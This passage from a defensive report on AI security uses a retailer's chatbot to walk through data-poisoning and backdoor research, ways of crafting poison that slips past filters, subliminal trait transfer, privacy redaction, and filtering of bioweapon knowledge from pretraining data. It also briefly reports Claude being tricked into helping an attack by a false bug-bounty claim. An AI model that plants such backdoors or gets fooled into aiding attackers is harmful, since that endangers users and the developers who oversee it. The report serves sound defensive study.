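| Choose from a list | The model picks one of a few fixed actions, such as "show order status", and never reads the result | Explain the result or answer follow-up questions about it |
| Plan first | The model fixes its sequence of actions before it reads any outside text | Change the plan because of something it finds |
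| Read separately | A model without tools reads each complaint alone and returns only "damaged", "late" or "other" | Notice a problem that appears only when somebody compares complaints |
| Forget the message | The model turns the message into a database query, and the system deletes the message before the model writes the reply | Use details from the message that the query left out |

All of these designs work poorly for tasks in which outside text is supposed to determine what happens next. An employee might ask an agent to do whatever a supplier's email requests, or to follow the installation instructions on a website. No program can separate the supplier's instructions from an attacker's if both arrive in the same email and involve the same kind of action. The company then has to limit the agent to a few harmless actions, have a person approve each step, or accept the risk.

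The retailer has an easier job, because most customers want one of a few things. It could handle refunds and address changes with fixed actions, and leave open-ended questions about products to a model that has no access to orders.

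## Vetting training data against poisoning

Limits on tools can contain the harm from a bad reply, but they don't stop the retailer's assistant from learning to give one. The retailer retrains the assistant every month on past chats, and anyone can start a chat, so an attacker could poison the training data. Two participants in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues recommended vetting such data before training on it.

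### How poison gets in

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Kakkad and colleagues recount that users sent it abuse, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse of its own. The attackers needed only a Twitter account. Tay learned as it talked, so nobody had time to check the material first. The retailer has up to a month to check a chat before the next retraining.

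Attackers can also poison training data through public web pages. Many image datasets are too large, or legally too risky, to distribute as files, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions and users download the pictures themselves. Some of the websites' domain names later expire, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

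To measure the harm poisoning could do, researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, one in every 400,000, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a picture of their choice 60% of the time.

An attacker can also poison training data through Wikipedia, even though volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. Developers train on complete copies of Wikipedia, which the site made twice a month by going through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. A false edit made just before then stays in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the website an hour later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get false edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles this way, though Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale.

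They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and pictures, and the only suspicious one belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Companies also buy data from contractors, download datasets that others have prepared, and train on text generated by another company's model. An attacker who controls one of these suppliers can poison a much larger share of the data than a customer or a Wikipedia vandal could.

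### The 250-document result

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, that could mean more than 150,000 documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used more text for larger models, as is usual, so the largest were trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each training set. Each poisoned document contained an extract from a genuine text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random words and word fragments. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish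 whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up just 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The larger models were trained on more clean text, but this did not protect them.

Gibberish is a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They also planted a more dangerous backdoor through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer harmful requests if they contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

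The figure of 250 documents applies only to the gibberish backdoor and to models of up to 13 billion parameters. The experiment did not test how many documents it would take to implant a subtler behaviour, such as leaking data in certain situations. The gibberish models also did not go through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that training might remove a backdoor. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

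### Seven checks

| Check | Poison it catches | Poison it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record where each item came from | None directly, but the retailer can limit how much one account contributes, and delete a source that turns out to be bad | Poison from a source the retailer trusts |
| Verify hashes or signatures | Files that somebody altered after the publisher released them | Poison that was there before the release |
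| Remove duplicates | One planted chat, sent hundreds of times | Copies with a few words changed |
| Flag outliers | Items unlike all the others, such as long runs of gibberish | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
| Check labels | False refund claims that somebody has marked as honest | Correctly labelled examples that still mislead the model |
| Review by hand | Content that a person recognises as wrong, such as an invented store policy | Anything outside the sample; patterns that people can't see |
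| Test the trained model | Bad behaviour on the test questions, whatever caused it | A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test |

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. A digital signature also shows who released the file. Checking hashes would stop the attack that uses expired domains, but it also rejects files with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues checked a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018 and found that 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of these matched the originals exactly. A strict check would have thrown out the other 1.8 million, although websites had presumably only resized or compressed most of them.

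Publishing hashes helps only if someone checks them. Two older collections of face photographs came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each could check them. After the researchers raised the problem, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish hashes.

A badly timed copy of Wikipedia can include malicious edits that volunteers have not yet corrected. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each copy back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted volunteers make in the meantime. This would catch about 90% of malicious edits, whereas waiting five minutes would catch 50%. The retailer could likewise leave the newest chats out of each retraining to allow time for complaints about them to arrive.

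Checking labels works against an attacker who has switched them, but it does not detect the clean-label poisoning that Kakkad and colleagues also describe, in which every label is right. The attacker might alter a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog, but the model represents it internally much as it does a particular picture of a cat. Training on the altered picture leads the model to classify that cat as a dog.

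How well hand review works depends on the size of the dataset. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 2.5% chance of containing any of them. The retailer has about 300,000 messages a month. If 250 of those are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has a 57% chance of including at least one, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

### What a filter leaves behind

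Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. After filtering,

0.10 × 250 = 25 poisoned documents remain

0.01 × 99,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000 good documents are gone

In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few, so 25 would probably be harmless and the filter would have defeated this attacker. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant more. If an attack needs *n* documents and the filter catches a share *c* of them, the attacker has to plant

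n / (1 − c)

For *n* = 250, that comes to 2,500 documents if *c* = 0.9 and 25,000 if *c* = 0.99. Whether this deters an attacker depends on how difficult and expensive it is to plant each document. Somebody who had bought 40,000 images for $60 would still have 4,000 after a filter caught 90% of them, four times as many as the test on LAION-400M used. A tenfold increase would be more of a burden for a customer who has to type each chat or write a program that does so unnoticed.

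The calculation also assumes that the filter has a 90% chance of catching each poisoned document, independently of the others. An attacker usually writes all the poison in the same way, so a filter that misses one document may miss nearly all of them. A 90% catch rate could mean that the filter removes all the poison from nine attackers in ten and none from the tenth.

Losing a million good documents shrinks the collection by only 1%. The loss matters more if the filter mostly removes one kind of text, such as a dialect that is rare in the data. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning that such filtering can erase the experiences of marginalised people. It isn't practical for staff to recover the good documents by hand, because reading all the flagged ones at a minute each would take nearly 17,000 hours.

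### Poison built to look normal

Outlier filters rely on poison lying far from clean data, as *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out, but an attacker can craft poison that lies close to it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters on simple classifiers. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of the examples in each class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, so the filters would have done well in a static test.

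They then designed attacks to get past the filters. Adding poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

One of Koh and colleagues' methods was to put the poisoned examples close together. The retailer might discard any refund claim that is very different from the five claims most like it. This would catch a single bizarre claim, but if an attacker submits six that are almost the same, each has five close neighbours and all six stay in. Removing exact duplicates doesn't help, because the attacker can vary each claim slightly. Other filters measure how far an example is from the average of its class, and a few planted examples hardly move that average. For these filters, Koh and colleagues calculated the most damaging examples that stayed within the cut-off.

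Their attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, which is more than most real attackers would know. But the result concerns the kind of small classifier the retailer might use for refund claims. Voting across models trained on separate parts of the data avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on recognising poisoned data.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

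All of these filters look for signs of poisoning in the data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They deleted every answer that contained anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it said "cat" more often than before.

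The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues saw it when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training and in 13% when there were none, compared with 9% before training. In the original experiments, the trait also did not pass between different families of models, so an attacker would have needed to know which model the victim was training.

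In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed that a teacher model can pass on a preference to students from several other model families, even after the training data is filtered. Their teacher was instructed to feel warmly about a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and answered ordinary questions as briefly as possible. They deleted every answer in which about 100 search patterns or a second language model detected the target. The remaining answers look harmless. For example, the teacher answered a question about what an API is with "A software intermediary."

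Filters that found every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset caught less than 6% of this poison. One of these filters was a language model that had been told the target and how the attack worked. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after training on data treated in different ways. Without poison, the rate was close to zero.

| Target | A random 10% removed | Filtered by the informed model | Every answer paraphrased |
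|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

None of the 11 treatments that Draganov and colleagues tested reliably stopped the attack. They call the reductions marginal, although paraphrasing more than halved the rate for three of the four targets. Paraphrasing still left a strong preference in every case. They didn't test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

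However, the attack requires a large share of the training data to be poisoned. Its strength depended on that share, whereas the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted depended on the number of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000, and in the main experiments all of the data was poisoned. A company that sold the retailer a complete set of training dialogues could do this, but a customer using the chat window couldn't.

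*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves against its developer's intentions.

Knowing where training text came from might expose a problem that the text itself doesn't reveal. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), one model's preference for dolphins passed to another model trained on its faithful paraphrases of other texts, almost as strongly when those texts contradicted the preference. The paper suggests recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. The retailer could ask a supplier for this information before buying, though it would have to trust the answer.

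Developers can also intervene during training. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limited how far a student model's internal calculations could move in the direction of a known trait. This cut the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a method that works when the developer doesn't know which trait to look for, but its experiments cover only one small model. According to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), earlier research found that mixing data from several teacher models can weaken the transfer of traits.

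### When clean data strengthens the poison

Mixing clean data into a poisoned training set doesn't always help. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the instruction. A student fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

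The likely reason is that all of the poisoned examples combine the same task with the same name. A student that sees only these examples can't tell which of the two goes with German, and it tends to connect German with the task, which is the more prominent. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve lists of numbers, so nothing shows. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

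L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where *nₚ* and *n꜀* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger. With their illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give

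1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

and with 100,000 closely matching clean lists

1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the match doesn't confirm the explanation. The formula also can't explain another of their results, in which a different model learned German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

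The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Researchers trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 mislabelled digits, each with a white patch in the corner, then tested it on kinds of digit they had never mislabelled. It gave the attacker's label to 9.8% of those with a patch. The rate rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 clean digits of the poisoned kinds, but fell to 6.2% when it included the same number of other digits instead. Similarly, in the subliminal learning experiment, the model produced no German when general instruction data replaced the clean number lists.

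Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models, almost always with LoRA. Unlike Nief and colleagues, they also saw the German answers when they trained all of a model's parameters, but in most of those runs the effect disappeared as training continued. Nobody has shown the effect in a large model or in training from scratch.

The finding still affects how the retailer should test purchased data. Suppose it trains a trial model on 5,000 purchased dialogues, finds nothing wrong, and then mixes the dialogues with 100,000 of its own chats. Those chats could supply the contrast that the backdoor needs, so the retailer has to test the model trained on the final mixture.

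Even then, the test has to include the trigger. In the German experiment, prompts with other names revealed no problem. Draganov and colleagues found something similar when they questioned models and had a second model judge the answers. The judge always flagged a model with a hidden preference that needed no trigger, and flagged a clean model 30% of the time. It did much worse on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

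The retailer can't test every phrase, but it can test whatever distinguishes one source of its data from the others, such as a supplier's standard greeting or a customer name that appears unusually often. Clarke and colleagues suggest deleting such marks before mixing the sources, which would remove the trigger. They haven't tested this on purchased data, but when they deleted the names from all the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment they tried.

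## Removing private and dangerous material from training data

Deleting names from training data can remove an attacker's trigger. A simpler reason to delete personal details is that a model can't reveal an address it never learned. This risk exists even when nobody has tampered with the data. The retailer's customers typed their addresses into the chat in good faith, and the assistant could repeat them to a stranger. The filtering that practitioners recommended to Kakkad and colleagues therefore included redacting personal details. Developers of large models also filter training data to keep the model from learning things such as how to make a biological weapon.

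### How a model comes to repeat its training text

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and it can predict most sentences from general patterns. Thousands of chats contain "Where is my parcel?", so the model doesn't have to memorise any one of them. But no general pattern predicts a particular customer's phone number, so the model can only get better at predicting it by memorising it, and a large model has room for many such details.

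A model that knew nothing about an eight-digit number would guess it correctly once in 100 million tries. If training has raised the probability of each correct digit to 90%, the chance of producing the whole number is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An attacker can try to extract a number from the training data by typing the words that came before it and letting the model continue the text.

A model is more likely to memorise repeated text, because each copy pushes the model's parameters in the same direction. If a customer writes to a retailer ten times about a refund, and the software quotes the whole earlier conversation each time, the same address could appear dozens of times in the stored chats. A model can also memorise text that appears only once if the text is unusual enough.

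The 25 developers interviewed for *We are not Future-ready* focused mostly on three kinds of privacy risk, including memorisation and leakage. They had heard of many protective measures, but only a handful, such as anonymisation, were widely used.

### Removing duplicates and personal details

Removing duplicates is the easier measure. A program can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near-copies by looking for long runs of words that two texts share. The refund customer's address then appears in the training data once instead of dozens of times, which makes a word-for-word leak less likely. The retailer loses little, because a thirtieth copy of a complaint barely improves the assistant. But removing duplicates does not protect an unusual detail that appeared only once.

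Redaction replaces personal details with a label such as ADDRESS, so the model can still learn from the rest of the conversation. A simple search can find card numbers and email addresses because they have a fixed format. Names are harder to find, and the software may miss a misspelt surname or redact a product name, such as that of a cushion called Victoria.

Even accurate redaction leaves many personal details in the training data. If 30,000 of the retailer's 300,000 monthly messages contain a personal detail and the software finds 98% of them, 600 messages a month still go into training with the detail intact.

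Redaction also misses details that identify someone only in combination. A customer might mention living in a town of 20,000, having a job that one resident in 1,000 has, and being born on 3 May. About 20 residents have that job, and the chance that any of the other 19 shares the birthday is about 5%. The message contains no name, but anyone who knows the town could probably work out who wrote it. Participant B7 in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues may have meant this kind of risk when warning of "indirect access to information of private nature".

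Deleting the most exposed records doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it can expose others. Researchers call this the privacy onion effect. How much a record stands out depends on the other records. If two customers ask about adapting a kitchen for a wheelchair, the model can learn from what their chats have in common. If the retailer deletes one chat, the other becomes the only example of its kind, and the model is more likely to memorise it. So the retailer has to test for leaks again after each round of deletions.

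The retailer can test for leaks by planting invented customers in the training data, some once and others ten times, and then trying to extract their addresses from the trained assistant. The retailer also has an advantage over developers of general models, because its assistant doesn't need to memorize any addresses. The assistant can look up the current customer's address in the order database after login, so redacting addresses aggressively doesn't make it less useful.

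### Deep Ignorance

Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove than an address, because it has no fixed format and overlaps with ordinary science. Removing it matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A user can switch off the screening models around them, and a little further training usually undoes their refusal training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They filtered the text in two stages:

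1. A program searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 15,231 research papers. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and rejected those it scored as too close to the dangerous topics.

Some versions of the filter skipped the second stage and rejected every document the word list had flagged. Each model was then trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and, in a final phase, on 50 billion tokens with more scientific material.

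O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% on the test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version that doesn't show the options together, and counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

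| Filter | Threat knowledge, multiple choice | Threat knowledge, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing would. Their higher scores on the multiple-choice version may partly reflect clues in the answer options. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce general ability, and the apparent gain in the third row comes almost entirely from one reading test.

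The filtered models were also hard to retrain on the removed knowledge, even when O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of biological-threat papers for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

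Filtering added at most 0.83% to the computing needed for training. The attack also took little computing, about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle for attackers. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and material for building a real weapon would be harder to get.

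The models were weak even for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original test. The experiment doesn't show how well a much more capable model could infer the removed information from the rest of its training data.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Its score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because the original model scored only 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered one lost 2.9 of those points. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code didn't drop significantly. They didn't test whether retraining would restore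 what the model had lost.

Their comparison of filters suggests that test scores can be a poor guide to choosing one. The most accurate of their six classifiers was a large language model with written instructions, but it cost too much to run on all the data. They used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, and the resulting model showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without a filter. They suspect the classifier test was unrepresentative, because a language model had written its documents and real web pages look different.

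### Filtering words instead of documents

A news report about Syria may contain two sentences about a disease. A document filter must keep or discard the whole report, but a token filter can remove just those sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Such models are too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology.

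A classifier marked every medical token in the training data. In one version of the method, the model could still read the marked tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead made it only as good as one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one stated that bone cysts were a type of bacteria. Performance fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

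Both methods worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

In an experiment that deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely suspicious, but this makes the model worse at everything else.

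### Knowledge in removable parts

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material, but in a part that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small share of a model's parameters for one topic. Text labelled as being on that topic could change only the reserved parameters. The researchers switched those parameters off for some of the other text, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

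This method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. Once the reserved part specialises in a topic, unlabelled text on that topic mostly changes the same part. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of those tokens in the training data. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

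They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining on biology, the same as for a model whose training data had excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model treated with RMU, a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model, needed only 13 million. Their method required about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

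By July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues had extended the idea to several topics at once. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), they gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Filtering would require a separately trained model for each combination of topics, so for five combinations the modules cut the amount of training to a fifth. Models with up to 5 billion parameters behaved much like ones trained on filtered data. But Roland and colleagues tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used.

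These methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead adapted existing mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. They copied the experts that the router chose unusually often for dangerous text, and trained only the copies on that text. They trained the original experts on general text with the copies left out, and the originals gradually lost their dangerous knowledge. They then deleted the copies and used RMU to remove any dangerous knowledge that remained.

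The original Qwen3.5 model scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio. Jin and colleagues' version scored 32.4%, which rose to 42.8% after 250 million tokens of ordinary further training. With the best rival method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back for this further training and deleted them again afterwards, as a developer would before a release. An outsider who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts and might deliberately train it on biology, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would resist that kind of attack.

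### What else the filters remove

The word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the dangerous documents in one test, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share was probably higher in the real training data, where dangerous documents are much rarer. Used alone, the list removed 8.4% of about 410 million web documents, or nearly 35 million.

Adding the classifier reduced the number of mistakes, but it still rejected a report on oil prices and an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, both of which mentioned Covid. It also rejected research on hepatitis B and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Losing documents like these might make an assistant for a medical supplies shop give worse answers, even if its general test scores looked normal.

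Filtering does the most damage to a model's performance in subjects close to the removed material. Chen and colleagues found that overly strict filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. When Shilov and colleagues filtered out biology articles, the model also got worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to confuse an attacker. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat test. They suspect that even false information made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

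### Why some bad text may be useful

Filtering seems to be less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects in which models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on more. A model that has seen insults may recognise them better and so learn more easily to avoid them.

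Filtering training data seems to remove dangerous abilities more effectively than rudeness. One possible explanation is that instructions for modifying a virus depend on precise facts that occur in few documents, so removing those documents removes the ability. A model can produce rude text by combining ordinary words, without any special facts. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

Rathi and Radford checked whether a model without medical knowledge could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, and still answered other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model trained with placeholders only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction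 wouldn't help a developer who wanted a model to refuse questions about infectious diseases but answer ones about neurology, because the filtered models were poor at telling the two apart.

### Information that arrives later

A model can still use dangerous information that was filtered out of its training data if the information appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a research abstract containing each answer, and the models trained on filtered data did well. An agent with a search tool could find such a text by itself, although a person with the same tool could often find it too.

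Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied text, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the text. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can still screen requests and replies. Because a model trained on filtered data can use the missing material when it is supplied, the developer could also give only trusted users access to a database of that material.

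The same limit applies to the retailer's customer data. Redaction keeps an address out of the assistant's parameters, but the assistant can still reveal the address if it retrieves the wrong customer's order.

### Which developers filter

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from training data by August 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading developers did at least basic filtering.

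OpenAI has been among the more specific companies about its filtering. According to documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), it filtered the training data for its open-weight model to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies keep the details of their filtering secret for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright. A company that builds on a filtered model therefore has to test for itself whether the filtering removed anything its customers need.

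## Ordinary security measures and the record of real incidents

Redacting addresses from the retailer's training data achieves little if a stranger can read the order database directly. Participants B1 and B12 in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues thought that basic security measures would prevent attacks. These measures are usually requiring logins, giving each account only the access it needs, installing updates, encrypting data and keeping logs. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, took a similar view: "The model is not where the vulnerability is".

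Neglect of ordinary security explains many known incidents, but not the attacks by people who used only the access the company had given them.

### Thirty-two incidents and a breach survey

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) built a database of 32 AI security incidents by adding newly collected cases to earlier reports, and examined each attacker's target and goal, the causes of the incident and the possible remedies. Published reports usually leave out details of the company and its AI system, so outsiders can't tell what the attacker wanted or how the company could have prevented the attack. Many incidents happened because someone hadn't followed established security or privacy practices. When attackers targeted the model itself, access control might have helped somewhat, but there was little research on what good practice would be.

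A collection of 32 cases can't show how common each cause is, but an earlier survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues gives a rough idea. Besides the five circumventions that were clearly attacks on machine learning, participants described six data breaches and four other ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency. Another nine answers had too little detail to classify. The researchers assumed that the data breaches were unrelated to machine learning, but they couldn't be sure.

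More recent figures come from a yearly study of companies that have suffered a data breach. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the 602 organisations studied had a breach of an AI model or application, up from 13% in the previous year's study (IBM, 2025). The most common causes, at 27% each, were compromised software connected to the AI and badly configured cloud services.

According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for their AI. But even among all 602 organisations, only 40% had such controls, and about 21% had an AI breach. Per 100 organisations, this means that about 4% of those with access controls had an AI breach (1.7 of 40), compared with 32% of those without (19.3 of 60).

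The gap is large, but the wording may explain part of it. People who have just had a breach are likely to say that their controls weren't "proper", while the 40% may include companies with weak controls. Companies that control access to their AI probably also do other things well. IBM sells access control, and the researchers it sponsored chose participants by judgement, not at random.

Breaches through connected software were the most common incidents, but they cost less on average ($4.37 million) than prompt injection ($5.89 million) or attacks that reconstruct training data by querying a model ($6.07 million). Only about 126 organisations had an AI breach of any kind, so each average comes from few cases.

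### Simple tricks that need no break-in

Some attackers don't need to get past a login. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a study cited in NIST's taxonomy, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found 100 phishing pages altered by methods such as cropping and blurring. A phishing detector may compare a picture of a web page with the real login pages of well-known companies. A blurred logo matches the original less closely, but a visitor in a hurry still recognises it. An attacker could also write the company's name in capitals, or delay showing the logo until the detector has taken its picture.

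Research on evasion often looks for the smallest change that fools a model. Criminals can make larger changes as long as victims still accept the page, so they have little need to calculate anything. However, the researchers searched only among pages that the detector had found hard to classify, so they would have missed any calculated changes that made the detector confidently wrong.

Simple tricks also work on language models. According to *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), somebody attacking the Mexican government got Claude to help by claiming to work for a bug bounty programme, which pays people to report flaws.

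Access control does little against such tricks, because the attacker uses the same route as other users. A company can limit how many queries each account makes, but the automated searches by Nasr and colleagues typically needed only 13 to 110 queries. A limit low enough to stop them would also restrict some honest customers.

### Six incidents and the five measures

On 28 February 2026, an automated attack program from the security firm CodeWall got into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's first-hand account, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the program found public documentation for more than 200 interfaces, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches in a database.

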